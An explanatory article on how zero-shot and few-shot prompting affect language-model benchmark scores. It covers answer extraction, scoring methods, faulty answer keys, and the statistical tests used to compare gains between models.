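# How few-shot examples change language model benchmark scores, and why the effect differs between models

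## What zero-shot and few-shot scores measure

A language model is a program that continues text by computing how probable each possible next piece of text is. Researchers test a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key, and report the share of questions it gets right. The text the model receives for each question is the prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and the test question. A few-shot prompt (k-shot, where k is the number of examples) also contains a few example questions with their answers filled in. Papers also call these examples demonstrations, exemplars or shots. The examples do not change the model's weights, which are the numbers set by its training.

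The same few-shot examples can leave one model's error rate unchanged, halve another's and raise a third's. Following one question through to its score helps show how.

### One question, two prompts

Here is a zero-shot prompt:

```
Answer the multiple-choice question with a single letter.

Which gas makes up most of Earth's atmosphere?
A. Oxygen
B. Nitrogen
C. Argon
D. Carbon dioxide
Answer:
```

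And here is the same question as a 2-shot prompt:

```
Answer the multiple-choice question with a single letter.

Which planet is closest to the Sun?
A. Venus
B. Mars
C. Mercury
D. Earth
Answer: C

How many sides does a hexagon have?
A. Six
B. Five
C. Seven
D. Eight
Answer: A

Which gas makes up most of Earth's atmosphere?
A. Oxygen
B. Nitrogen
C. Argon
D. Carbon dioxide
Answer:
```

The fixed wording and layout around the questions is the prompt template. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, write the path from prompt to answer as a chain of functions. Slightly simplified, it is

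ŷ = φ(M(π(x, Dₖ)))

Here π builds the prompt from the test question x and the k examples Dₖ, the model M turns the prompt into output text, and φ is a program that searches that text for a final answer, a step called answer extraction. φ returns either one of the allowed answers or a symbol for "nothing valid found". The parse failure rate is the share of outputs for which φ returns that symbol. The question scores 1 if the extracted answer ŷ matches the key and 0 otherwise.

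Suppose a model continues the zero-shot prompt with "Nitrogen, at about 78 percent". A program that looks for a standalone letter from A to D finds none, so the question scores 0. After the two examples, the same model writes "B" and scores 1. Both answers are correct, so a program that also accepted the text of an option would have recorded no gain.

Zero-shot prompts also vary. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, found that four public code libraries each use a different template for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions. Some templates ask for step-by-step thinking, and some specify the exact format of the last line. When the group varied the prompt and the sampling settings for gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the test is too small to distinguish that spread from noise. Prompt sensitivity is how much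 answers or scores change when the prompt changes but the task does not. It is separate from the gain from examples, since a model can be very sensitive to the prompt and gain little from examples, or the reverse.

### GPT-3 and the origin of the terms

The terms "zero-shot" and "few-shot", as used here, come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. At the time, researchers usually fine-tuned a model for each new task, updating its weights on thousands of labelled cases. Brown and colleagues instead put examples into the prompt, typically 10 to 100, as many as fitted into the 2,048 tokens (word pieces) that GPT-3 could read at once. They compared this few-shot setting with one-shot, which gives one example, and zero-shot, which gives only an instruction. They thought zero-shot was "unfairly hard" in some cases,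 because even a person may not be able to tell from an instruction alone what form the answer should take. They intended the terms to be neutral on whether a model learns a new task from the examples or recognizes one from its training.

GPT-3's accuracy, in percent, moved very unevenly:

| Benchmark | What the model must do | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebQuestions | Answer factual questions from memory | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
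| LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| HellaSwag | Pick the best ending to a story or set of instructions | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 |
| Winograd | Decide what a pronoun refers to | 88.3 | 89.7 | 88.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | Answer school science questions | 51.4 | 53.2 | 51.5 |

LAMBADA is the easiest of these to explain. Nothing in a bare passage indicates that exactly one word should follow, so the model also gives probability to longer continuations. The few-shot prompt presented each passage as a fill-in-the-blank exercise, and the examples showed that the answer should be one word. The zero-shot prompt used a different layout, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the examples. A single example lowered the score, and the few-shot layout lowered the smallest GPT-3 model's score by almost 20 points.

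Brown and colleagues suspected that the questions in WebQuestions, or the style of their answers, were unlike GPT-3's training text. The scores do not distinguish between these two explanations. GPT-3's score on ARC-Challenge barely rose with few-shot examples, even though the model still got almost half the questions wrong, so a small gain does not mean that a model had little room to improve.

### Why examples came in, and why many benchmarks dropped them

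GPT-3 was a base model, meaning its developers had trained it only to continue text. Such a model might not answer a bare question, because in ordinary text a question can be followed by another question, a digression or a list. Examples give it a pattern to continue. In *Lecture 12*, from a course on later stages of model training, Lambert describes prompts with three to eight or more examples as the norm for base models. Five examples became standard for MMLU, a multiple-choice test with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, and eight for GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems.

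In 2022, Wei and colleagues showed that if the answers in the examples include intermediate steps, the model also writes out steps before its answer, called a chain of thought. Kojima and colleagues then got a similar effect with no examples by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. Researchers call the two methods few-shot and zero-shot chain of thought.

Later training made both uses less necessary. Developers train instruction-tuned models further to follow requests, so a sentence asking the model to answer with a letter often replaces five examples. They train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering, so these models don't need examples that show the working. In the notes to *simple evals*, its library of evaluation code, OpenAI describes few-shot prompts as "carryovers from evaluating base models" and prefers zero-shot prompts as closer to real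 use. According to Lambert, everyone was evaluating instruction-tuned and reasoning models zero-shot by early 2025.

A stronger reason to drop examples is that they can make a good model look worse. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested Mathstral, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned for mathematics, on GSM8K. It scored 83.8% when given only the problem statement and at most 74.2% with examples from the dataset. They conclude that the few-shot convention now understates what such models can do. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, likewise found that examples did not improve reasoning in recent strong models, though they did help weaker and older ones.

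Whether a model is base or instruction-tuned only roughly predicts how much examples help it. In *FewMMBench* (2026), a test of models that take images as well as text, some base models gained more than ten points from examples, while instruction-tuned ones gained little. But in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026), the base version of Qwen3-14B solved 97.7% of GSM8K problems without examples and 96.2% with them. These figures count a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts succeeds, so they are weak evidence about single attempts, but they show that a base model can work out the task without examples.

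### Two ways to score multiple choice

In the atmosphere question above, a program read the text that the model generated. The alternative is to generate nothing and compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the options. For an option y made of ℓ tokens, following a prompt x, the program adds up the log-probability of each token given everything before it:

L(y | x) = Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

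The option with the highest total is counted as the model's answer. Each extra token lowers the total, so evaluators often divide it by the length ℓ to avoid penalizing options just for being long.

This method has two common variants, which *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) compares. In cloze scoring, the program appends each option to the question separately, without showing the model the other options. In lettered scoring, the prompt lists all the options, and the program compares the probabilities of their letters.

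The scoring method can affect a benchmark score more than the choice of model does. In 2023 Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced a puzzling MMLU result to differences in scoring. LLaMA-65B scored 0.637 when the program checked the letter it generated, 0.636 when the program compared the probabilities of the four letters, and 0.488 when it compared the probabilities of the full answers, letter and text together. GPT-NeoX-20B instead scored higher on the full answers, with 0.333 against 0.256 for the generated letter, which is about what guessing yields.

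In an example from the same post, the most probable next token was "Zygote", which was not one of the options. Scoring based on generated text marks that wrong, but scoring that compares only the probabilities of the four option letters can still mark it correct if the right letter is the most probable of the four. Probability scoring therefore has no parse failures, so examples cannot raise the score by preventing them. That fits the flat GPT-3 results on HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge, where Brown and colleagues compared option probabilities. It is not a full explanation, because GPT-3's score on OpenBookQA, another multiple-choice science test that they scored by probabilities, rose from 57.6% to 65.4%.

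Evaluators cannot always choose between scoring token probabilities and scoring generated text. Stanford's HELM project switched to scoring generated answer letters because many companies' interfaces no longer supplied token probabilities (Stanford CRFM, *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, 2024). *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) uses probabilities for open-weight models and generated text for closed ones, so any comparison between the two groups is partly a comparison of scoring methods.

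### Points and proportions

The gain from examples, in percentage points, is e₀ − eₖ, where e₀ is the zero-shot error rate and eₖ is the error rate with k examples on the same questions. The relative error reduction is (e₀ − eₖ) / e₀.

Cutting the error rate from 40% to 20% or from 4% to 2% is a relative reduction of 50%, but accuracy rises by 20 points in the first case and 2 in the second. Point gains and relative error reductions can also rank the same results differently. GPT-3 gained 27.1 points on WebQuestions and 10.2 on LAMBADA, but the relative error reduction was about 32% on WebQuestions and 43% on LAMBADA, because GPT-3 made far fewer zero-shot errors on LAMBADA.

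A gain in percentage points shows how many more questions a model answers correctly, but it makes strong models look unresponsive to examples, since a model with a 4% error rate cannot gain more than 4 points. Relative error reduction corrects for this but is unstable when errors are few. On a 200-question test, going from 4% to 2% means going from eight errors to four, which halves the errors. With two more wrong answers, the reduction would be only a quarter. Neither measure is best in general, so it is safest to report both the zero-shot and few-shot error rates, which let readers calculate either one.

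### Ceilings and wrong answer keys

A benchmark's true ceiling is usually below 100% because some of its questions are faulty. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked samples from fifteen older benchmarks by hand. In one problem, there are 14 bags, the question is how many bags there are, and the official answer is 2. In another, the text first gives the number of stalls as ten and later as twenty. Vendrow and colleagues estimate that about 5% of GSM8K questions are faulty. For MMLU, *Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on an Arabic-centred model, cites an estimate of 6.49%. It also cites a practical limit of about 96% on ArabicMMLU, a separate test, because some answer keys are wrong. Faults also spread when developers build new benchmarks from old ones. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) reports that errors from MMLU persist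 in its successor, MMLU-Pro.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, give each question its own ceiling. They borrow a formula from the statistics of human testing, in which the probability that a model matches the key is

P = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

θ is the model's ability, b the question's difficulty, a how sharply the question separates strong from weak models, and σ an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The floor c is roughly the chance of a lucky guess. The ceiling d is the probability that an arbitrarily strong model would match the key. When they fitted this to the answers of 114 models, soundly keyed questions clustered near d = 1, while wrongly keyed ones formed a separate group with d close to c. More ability does not help on a question like that.

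Wrong answer keys distort relative error reduction in particular. If 5% of a benchmark's keys are wrong, and a model is marked wrong on all of those questions and makes real mistakes on another 2%, its measured error rate is 7%. If examples halve the real mistakes, the measured rate falls to 6%, a relative reduction of 14% instead of the true 50%. Faulty questions can also distort rankings. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-last to second among the models compared on GSM8K after the faulty questions were revised.

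Some errors near the ceiling are real failures, though. On most of the benchmarks that Vendrow and colleagues cleaned, faulty questions accounted for more than half of the apparent failures, but the real failures that remained included some on very simple problems. Models can also score above the ceiling. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audits a collection of scanned documents in which about 10.5% of the labels are wrong, yet the best published accuracy on it is 98.8%, which a model can only reach by reproducing most of the wrong labels.

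### Three sources of error that examples can affect

Apart from faulty questions, a measured error can have three causes, and few-shot examples can affect each of them. The answer may be correct but not in the form the extraction program expects, like "Nitrogen" above. The model may have misread the task, as when GPT-3 gave probability to continuations of several words on LAMBADA, where the answer is a single word. Or the model may be unable to do the task.

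A zero-shot error rate of 40% could be any mixture of these. Even very low scores are ambiguous. In tests by Brown and colleagues, GPT-3 correctly removed stray symbols from inside a word 8% of the time without examples and 67% of the time with them, but it restored words spelled backwards less than 1% of the time, however many examples they supplied.

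## How the same examples affect different models

In July 2026 Dwivedi and Soni published a small experiment in which the same examples helped some models and hurt others. They gave five models 200 news articles to sort by topic, first with no examples and then with 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8. Other tests from 2026, some on much stronger models, found similarly uneven effects. But two pairs of scores are not enough to show that two models really respond differently.

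### Five models on AG News

The articles came from AG News, a standard dataset for topic classification, and the categories were World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology. The instruction was to reply with only the category name. Each example was an article followed by its category. Dwivedi and Soni took the examples from a part of AG News they did not test on, and gave all five models the same ones.

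They scored the answers by macro-F1. For a category such as Sports, precision P is the share of articles labelled Sports that are about sports, and recall R is the share of sports articles that the model labelled Sports. The category's F1 is 2PR / (P + R). Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the four categories' F1 scores, and a perfect score is 1.

| Model | 0 examples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
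| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

(The last row gives the scores after Dwivedi and Soni repaired an extraction program that had rejected many of that model's answers.)

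A single example raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 0.525 to 0.865, but with eight examples it fell almost back to 0.525. Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o-mini gained at most 0.036 and 0.052. Llama 4 Scout and Llama 3.3 70B scored lower with any number of examples than with none. The models' ranking also depends on the number of examples. Llama 3.3 70B ranks first of the five with no examples and last with two.

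To see which changes could be chance, Dwivedi and Soni shuffled each model's predictions between the two prompts 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the scores differed by at least as much as the real ones, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value was below 0.0001 for Llama 3.1 8B's gain with two examples and for Llama 3.3 70B's losses with two, five and eight. It was 0.23 for Gemini Flash Lite's gain and 0.12 for GPT-4o-mini's. They list no p-value for Llama 4 Scout, but its 95% confidence intervals with no examples (0.829 to 0.921) and with one (0.633 to 0.754) do not overlap.

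Examples may have helped Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o-mini even though neither gain was statistically significant. Dwivedi and Soni estimate that reliably detecting a gain of 0.04 would take at least 700 articles. But the measured gains of 0.036 and 0.052 are probably slightly too high, because Dwivedi and Soni chose the best of five example counts using the same articles on which they measured the gains. With five examples, a common default, Gemini Flash Lite gained only 0.013.

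1 − F1 can be very different from the error rate. Suppose 90 of 100 articles are about sports and 10 about world affairs, and a model labels all of them Sports. Its error rate is 10%. Its F1 is 0.95 for Sports and 0 for World, so macro-F1 is 0.47 and 1 − F1 is 0.53. The two numbers are probably closer on the AG News sample, which is much more balanced, with 43 to 58 articles per category. Still, the 72% fall in Llama 3.1 8B's 1 − F1, from 0.475 to 0.134, is not the same as a 72% fall in its error rate.

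Dwivedi and Soni sort the five models into four types of behaviour. As a rule of thumb, they suggest avoiding examples if a model's zero-shot F1 is above 0.85 and adding one or two if it is below 0.70. With four types for five models, the grouping describes the results more than it explains them. Gemini Flash Lite and Llama 4 Scout had zero-shot scores within 0.01 of each other, but one gained slightly from examples while the other lost up to 0.18, so nobody could have predicted the effect on these two from their zero-shot scores alone.

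The experiment is also limited to one dataset and five models, all of them old or small by late 2026. It used one fixed selection of examples. With one, two or three examples, at least one of the four categories had no example, and a different selection would have left out different categories. The jumps in Llama 4 Scout's row may therefore reflect which examples it was given as much as how many.

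### Ten sets of examples instead of one

In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) tested five small instruction-tuned models with ten random sets of examples. The task was natural language inference, or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The three datasets were MNLI, with the labels entailment, contradiction and neutral; QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences that may answer them; and SciTail, which draws on school science. They compared the probabilities of the possible labels instead of reading generated text.

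This table gives macro-F1 with no examples, and then with whichever number of examples worked best, averaged over the ten sets:

| Model | QNLI | MNLI | SciTail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 0.840 → 0.841 | 0.687 → 0.718 | 0.725 → 0.728 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.887 → 0.896 | 0.799 → 0.809 | 0.838 → 0.862 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.771 → 0.822 | 0.634 → 0.686 | 0.782 → 0.865 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.624 → 0.731 | 0.395 → 0.454 | 0.322 → 0.566 |
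| Phi-4-mini | 0.666 → 0.819 | 0.508 → 0.806 | 0.412 → 0.745 |

On QNLI, few-shot examples did not change Mistral's score, but they cut the gap between Phi-4-mini's score and a perfect score by almost half. The evaluation program compared the probabilities each model assigned to the labels, so answers it failed to extract can't explain this difference. The models with the lowest zero-shot scores mostly gained the most, but on SciTail, Llama 3.1 8B started above Mistral and still gained far more.

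As in the AG News study, Dikaios and colleagues picked the best setting after seeing the results, which matters a lot for Phi-4-mini on MNLI. Its predictions collapsed with one to five examples, and it caught up with Gemma 2 only with more than eight. A researcher who tested only the five-example setting would have concluded that examples severely hurt Phi-4-mini's performance on this task, even though 15 examples raise its score by 30 points.

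Dikaios and colleagues tested a different hypothesis from Dwivedi and Soni. They used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether example sets tend to score above the zero-shot prompt. Most of their p-values are 0.005, which the usual approximation gives when all ten sets beat zero-shot. This is the lowest value possible with ten sets, so Gemma 2's gain of 0.009 on QNLI and Phi-4-mini's gain of 0.153 have the same p-value. Mistral's p-values were 0.30 on QNLI and 0.90 on SciTail.

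### Frontier models

Stronger models also differ in how much examples help them. *Getting the Parameters Right* (2026) tested four frontier models on tool calls, the structured requests a model writes to have other software run a function. On BFCL, one of seven datasets, three examples raised GPT-5.4's share of exactly correct calls from 5.7% to 61.6%. Without examples, it mostly failed to write calls that the scoring program could read. The other three models gained 9 to 13 points on BFCL with three examples. On the other six datasets, scores changed by a few points at most.

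In another test, examples hurt the same model badly. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 whether each of 154 contract clauses contained a promise not to sue. It got 83 right with the standard few-shot prompt for this task, and 143 right with a prompt containing only the rule, the clause and a request to answer yes or no. The few-shot prompt made it answer yes to 98.7% of the clauses, though only about half contained such a promise. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 each scored above 87% with the same kind of few-shot prompt, so the examples did not severely lower their scores, but these results don't show that the examples helped.

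Examples raised GPT-5.4's score by 56 points in one test and lowered it by 39 in another, so whether they help this model depends on the task and the prompt.

In other cases, examples changed scores very little. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) had GPT-5 predict which of two research ideas would do better. Adding three examples changed its accuracy by less than one point at each reasoning setting: from 57.65% to 57.89% at low, from 59.61% to 59.03% at medium and from 61.10% to 60.41% at high. In *Qiskit QuantumKatas* (2026), 16 models solved an average of 55.4% of quantum programming exercises with no examples and 57.8% with five, and GPT-5.5 was among those that gained little.

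Examples can still improve strong models' scores. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tested GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus on an artificial task that requires tracking positions on a graph, with 0, 2, 8 and 32 examples. The stronger models gained substantially, and GPT-6.1-Terra passed 80% with 32 examples. The models ran with reasoning off or set to low and replies capped at 16 tokens, so the result may not carry over to a model that is free to reason before answering.

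Among older models, few-shot examples can help one model and hurt another on the same task. In *Separating Clicks from Baits* (2026), a study of misleading YouTube thumbnails, examples raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy, barely changed GPT-4o's and lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) reports a similar split among open models. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 71.8 with no examples to between 87.0 and 93.1 in the five few-shot conditions, while Llama-2-7B's fell from 93.6 to between 48.0 and 88.7.

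### One model on altered questions

The gain can also change when the model and the examples stay the same and only the questions change. Xu, Uemura and colleagues (2026), in *MGSM-Pro*, took 248 school maths problems in nine languages and wrote new versions of them. Some have new numbers. Others contain an irrelevant sentence, for instance about an uncle who brings someone 41 apples every week. The researchers then tested GPT-OSS 20B with no examples and with eight from the original training set in each language. These are its accuracies in percent, averaged over the languages:

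| Version of the questions | 0 examples | 8 examples | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 67.0 | 67.8 | +0.8 |
| New numbers | 60.1 | 62.4 | +2.3 |
| Irrelevant sentence and new names | 58.6 | 63.9 | +5.3 |
| Irrelevant sentence and new numbers | 53.0 | 58.2 | +5.2 |

Examples barely helped this model on the original benchmark, but they raised its average accuracy by more than five points on the versions with irrelevant text. They probably didn't do this by teaching the model to ignore distracting sentences, since the examples contained none and the results were similar when Xu and colleagues added some. The effect also differed between languages. On the original questions, accuracy rose by 4.5 points in Amharic and fell by 2.4 in Yoruba.

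Xu and colleagues ran this comparison only on GPT-OSS 20B because the other models often did worse with examples than without. The five-point gain therefore comes from an atypical model, chosen partly because examples tend not to lower its score.

### Testing one model's gain

Both prompts use the same questions, and this makes the comparison much more precise than it would be with two separate samples. Most questions usually come out the same way under both prompts and say nothing about the difference. The evidence is in the ones that change. Let b be the number of questions that the examples fixed (wrong without them, right with them) and c the number of new errors (right without them, wrong with them). On n questions, the gain is (b − c) / n, and its standard error, a measure of how far chance in the choice of questions typically moves it, is

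SE = √( [ (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)² ] / n )

Take two invented models, A and B, on the same 500 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors without examples | 50 | 100 |
| Errors with examples | 50 | 50 |
| Fixed | 15 | 60 |
| New errors | 15 | 10 |
| Gain, in points | 0 | 10 |
| Standard error, in points | 1.1 | 1.6 |

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to each side. For model B it runs from 6.8 to 13.2 points, so the examples clearly helped. For model A it runs from −2.1 to 2.1. Two points is ten questions, or a fifth of model A's errors, so the data are consistent with the examples removing a fifth of its errors or adding a fifth more. Treating the two prompts as separate samples would have given standard errors of 1.9 for model A and 2.2 for model B, instead of 1.1 and 1.6.

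The examples may also have affected model A without changing its score, since its answers to 30 questions changed. Some of those changes may be random, because many evaluations sample the model's words at random. Running the zero-shot prompt twice and comparing the answers would show how many change by chance.

When few questions change between right and wrong, the standard error is unreliable and an exact McNemar's test is better. It assumes that if the examples made no difference, each change would be equally likely to be a fix or a new error. If a third model makes 6 errors on 100 questions without examples and 3 with them, from 4 fixes and 1 new error, its errors have halved, just like model B's. Under the test's assumption, five changes would split at least as unevenly as four to one in 12 cases out of 32, so p = 0.375. With the same proportions on 500 questions (20 fixes and 5 new errors),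 p would be 0.004.

This matters for real results near the top of a benchmark. On the original English questions in MGSM-Pro, GPT-OSS 20B went from 95.6% to 97.6% with examples. On 248 questions, that is a drop from 11 errors to 6, or 45%. Yet even if the examples fixed five questions and broke none, the exact test gives p = 0.06. *Confidently Wrong* found a similarly small difference between GPT-5.4 without examples and the paper's own rule-checking engine, but with p = 0.016. Only the engine got seven of the clauses right, and there were none that only GPT-5.4 got right.

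Total error counts are sometimes enough to show that a difference isn't due to chance. GPT-5.4 made 11 errors on the contract clauses without examples and 71 with them. The examples can have fixed at most those 11 errors, which would mean all 71 errors made with examples were new. Even a split of 71 new errors to 11 fixes is far more uneven than chance would explain.

McNemar's test assumes that the questions are independent. Xu and colleagues also used it to compare reasoning in English with reasoning in the language of the question, on 1,240 pairs of answers per language. Those pairs came from five versions of each of 248 problems. A model that misreads one version will often misread the others, so the pairs provide less evidence than 1,240 independent pairs would. Averaging over the five versions first would be safer.

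In *AMLworld-Compact*, Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues (2026) asked seven open-weight models whether transactions in two synthetic banking datasets were part of money laundering, with 12 examples and with none. They weighted the results to estimate F1 on the full test data, where F1 is tiny because fewer than one transaction in 800 is illicit. Of the 14 differences in F1 between the two prompts, 13 have 95% intervals that include zero. The exception is GPT-OSS-20B, which scored lower with examples on one dataset.

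These intervals are deliberately wide and do not use the pairing. Nitarach and colleagues also give paired standard errors, which can lead to a different conclusion. On the other dataset, GPT-OSS-20B lost 0.0098 percentage points. The wide interval for that loss runs from −0.0244 to 0.0056, which includes zero, but the paired standard error is 0.0020, which puts the loss almost five standard errors from zero. The paired figure may be too small, because its formula assigns no uncertainty to any group of sampled transactions where the model always gave the same answer. The true uncertainty is probably somewhere between the two.

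Neither figure is good evidence of how much examples help, though, because the models flagged so many transactions that they did about as well as a program that flags everything. The prompts also did not mark which transaction to judge. Examples helped more clearly when the models had to identify which laundering pattern a transaction belonged to. They raised the F1 of all seven models on one dataset, by 5.3 points on average, and of six on the other.

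### Testing whether two gains differ

If examples produce a significant gain for one model but not for another, that doesn't show that they help the first model more. Suppose examples add 4 points to model C's score and 2.5 points to model D's, each with a standard error of 1.8. The first gain is significant (p = 0.03) and the second is not (p = 0.16). But the difference between the gains is 1.5 points with a standard error of 2.5 (p = 0.56), which is almost no evidence that the two models respond differently.

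The difference itself needs a test. For every question, score each model's change as 1 for a fix, −1 for a new error and 0 for no change, and subtract model A's score from model B's. The average of these numbers is the difference between the gains, and their standard deviation divided by √n is its standard error. If the changes in the two models are unrelated, this comes to

SE = √( SE_A² + SE_B² )

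For models A and B, the standard error of the difference is √(1.1² + 1.6²) ≈ 1.9 points. The difference of 10 points is about five times as large, so the examples did help model B more on these questions. If the examples tend to correct both models' answers to the same questions, the standard error is smaller. If they tend to correct one model's answers to the same questions that they make the other get wrong, it could reach 2.7 points at worst, and the difference would still be significant.

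When models start from different error rates, as these two do, relative error reduction may be the fairer comparison. To test whether it differs between the models, one can compare the logarithms of their ratios eₖ / e₀, the error rate with examples divided by the rate without. The squared standard error of each logarithm is approximately (b + c) / (x₀ xₖ), where x₀ and xₖ are the numbers of errors without and with examples. The ratio is 1 for model A and 0.5 for model B, and the logarithms differ by 0.69 with a standard error of 0.16, so the conclusion also holds for relative error reduction.

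The AG News scores allow a rough version of the test. Llama 3.1 8B gained 0.341 with two examples and Gemini Flash Lite gained 0.036. The difference of 0.305 has a standard error of about 0.05, estimated from the published confidence intervals and assuming the scores are independent. So these two models responded differently to these examples. The gains of GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash Lite differ by 0.016, with a standard error of about 0.04, so it is unclear which of the two gained more.

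### Resampling the examples

All the standard errors so far treat the examples as fixed. They estimate how much the results would vary with new questions and the same examples, but a claim that examples help a model is usually meant to cover other examples too.

Schoch and Ji (2025), in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, measured how much the choice of examples matters for eight models on eight language tasks. They drew five sets of 20 examples, put each set in 20 random orders, and added the examples to the prompt one at a time, testing the model at every step. Averaged over all sets and orders, most of the improvement comes within the first eight examples, and then the scores level off. For a single set in a single order, however, the scores keep rising and falling all the way to 20 examples.

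The results with a single example show most clearly why testing only one prompt is unreliable. For nearly all models and datasets, some examples put the score above its zero-shot level and others put it below. A researcher using one prompt could therefore report that examples help the model or that they hurt it, depending on which example they happened to draw.

These were older models with at most 13 billion parameters. Schoch and Ji expect the result to hold for larger models because it was consistent across the sizes they tried, but they did not test this. The newer inference study suggests that the variation depends heavily on the model and the task. The intervals that Dikaios and colleagues published imply that the standard deviation of F1 between example sets was about 0.2 points for Gemma 2 on QNLI, 3.6 for Phi-4-mini on SciTail and 7.5 for Llama 3.2 3B on SciTail. One example set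 would therefore have been enough to evaluate Gemma 2 on QNLI, but the score for Llama 3.2 3B on SciTail would have depended heavily on which set was used.

More questions don't solve this problem. If τ is the standard deviation of the gain between example sets and m the number of sets, the total standard error is roughly

SE_total = √( SE_questions² + τ²/m )

Model B's standard error from the questions is 1.6 points. If τ is 3.6 points, as for Phi-4-mini on SciTail, the total standard error with one example set is 3.9 points. Using ten times as many questions would reduce it only to 3.6, while using ten example sets on the original 500 questions would reduce it to 2.0.

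This can invalidate the comparison between models. If model A's gain varied between sets as much as model B's, and independently of it, the 10-point difference from a single set would have a standard error of about 5.5 points and would no longer be significant. If the sets that help one model most also help the other most, most of that variation cancels out, but a test with one set can't show whether this happens.

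To find out, an evaluator can draw ten or more sets of examples from questions outside the test, shuffle the order within each set, and give every set to every model. Each set gives one difference between the two gains. To get an interval that accounts for chance in both the test questions and the example sets, the evaluator randomly resamples both with replacement, recalculates the average difference, repeats this several thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results.

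When Schoch and Ji selected the examples that had done best on average, scores became steadier but were lower than with random examples whenever the prompt held more than one example. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which presents a base model, found that the quality and length of examples could substantially change reasoning scores, and that the effect differed between models. For their own evaluations, the developers chose examples that gave consistently strong results across several models. This is a reasonable way to show what each model can do, but the measured gain will tend to be higher than the gain from typical examples.

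Resampling the examples is unnecessary when the claim is about one particular prompt. If a benchmark prescribes five fixed examples, or a company always uses the same three in its product, only the score with those examples matters, and a paired test on the questions is enough.

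## Examples that correct the form of the answer

As in the atmosphere question, examples can raise a model's score just by making its answers readable to the scoring program. If f is the parse failure rate and a is the accuracy on the answers the program can read, then

measured accuracy = (1 − f) × a

Take two invented models that are equally good at the task:

| | Model X | Model Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
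| Accuracy on readable answers (a) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Parse failure rate without examples (f) | 0 | 1/9 |
| Error rate without examples | 10% | 20% |
| Parse failure rate with examples | 0 | 0 |
| Error rate with examples | 10% | 10% |

The examples leave Model X's error rate unchanged and halve Model Y's, though neither model became more able.

This assumes that the answers the program could not read were right as often as the rest. They may not have been, for instance if a model rambles most on the questions it finds hardest. In practice a usually changes along with f, and the gain then splits exactly into two parts:

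gain = (f₀ − fₖ) × ā + (aₖ − a₀) × (1 − f̄)

The subscript 0 marks values without examples, the subscript k marks values with examples, and a bar marks the average of the two. The first part comes from readability and the second from accuracy on readable answers.

Parse failure rates vary widely between models. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports them for a program that searches for answers with fixed text patterns. On ARC-Challenge, the program failed to parse 97.6% of the answers from the smallest EuroLLM model (1.7 billion parameters) and none from the 9-billion-parameter version. The rate also varies by benchmark. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, it was 8.1% on ARC-Challenge and 47.4% on MMLU-Pro.

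If f is close to 1, the score says almost nothing about a. In *Procedural-skill SFT across capacity tiers* (2026), Qwen3.5-4B solved 0 of 200 tasks before further training. For 167 of them the program accepted only answers on a line starting with "ANSWER:", and spot checks found replies that reasoned correctly but lacked that line. (The missing line can't explain the failures on the other 33 tasks.)

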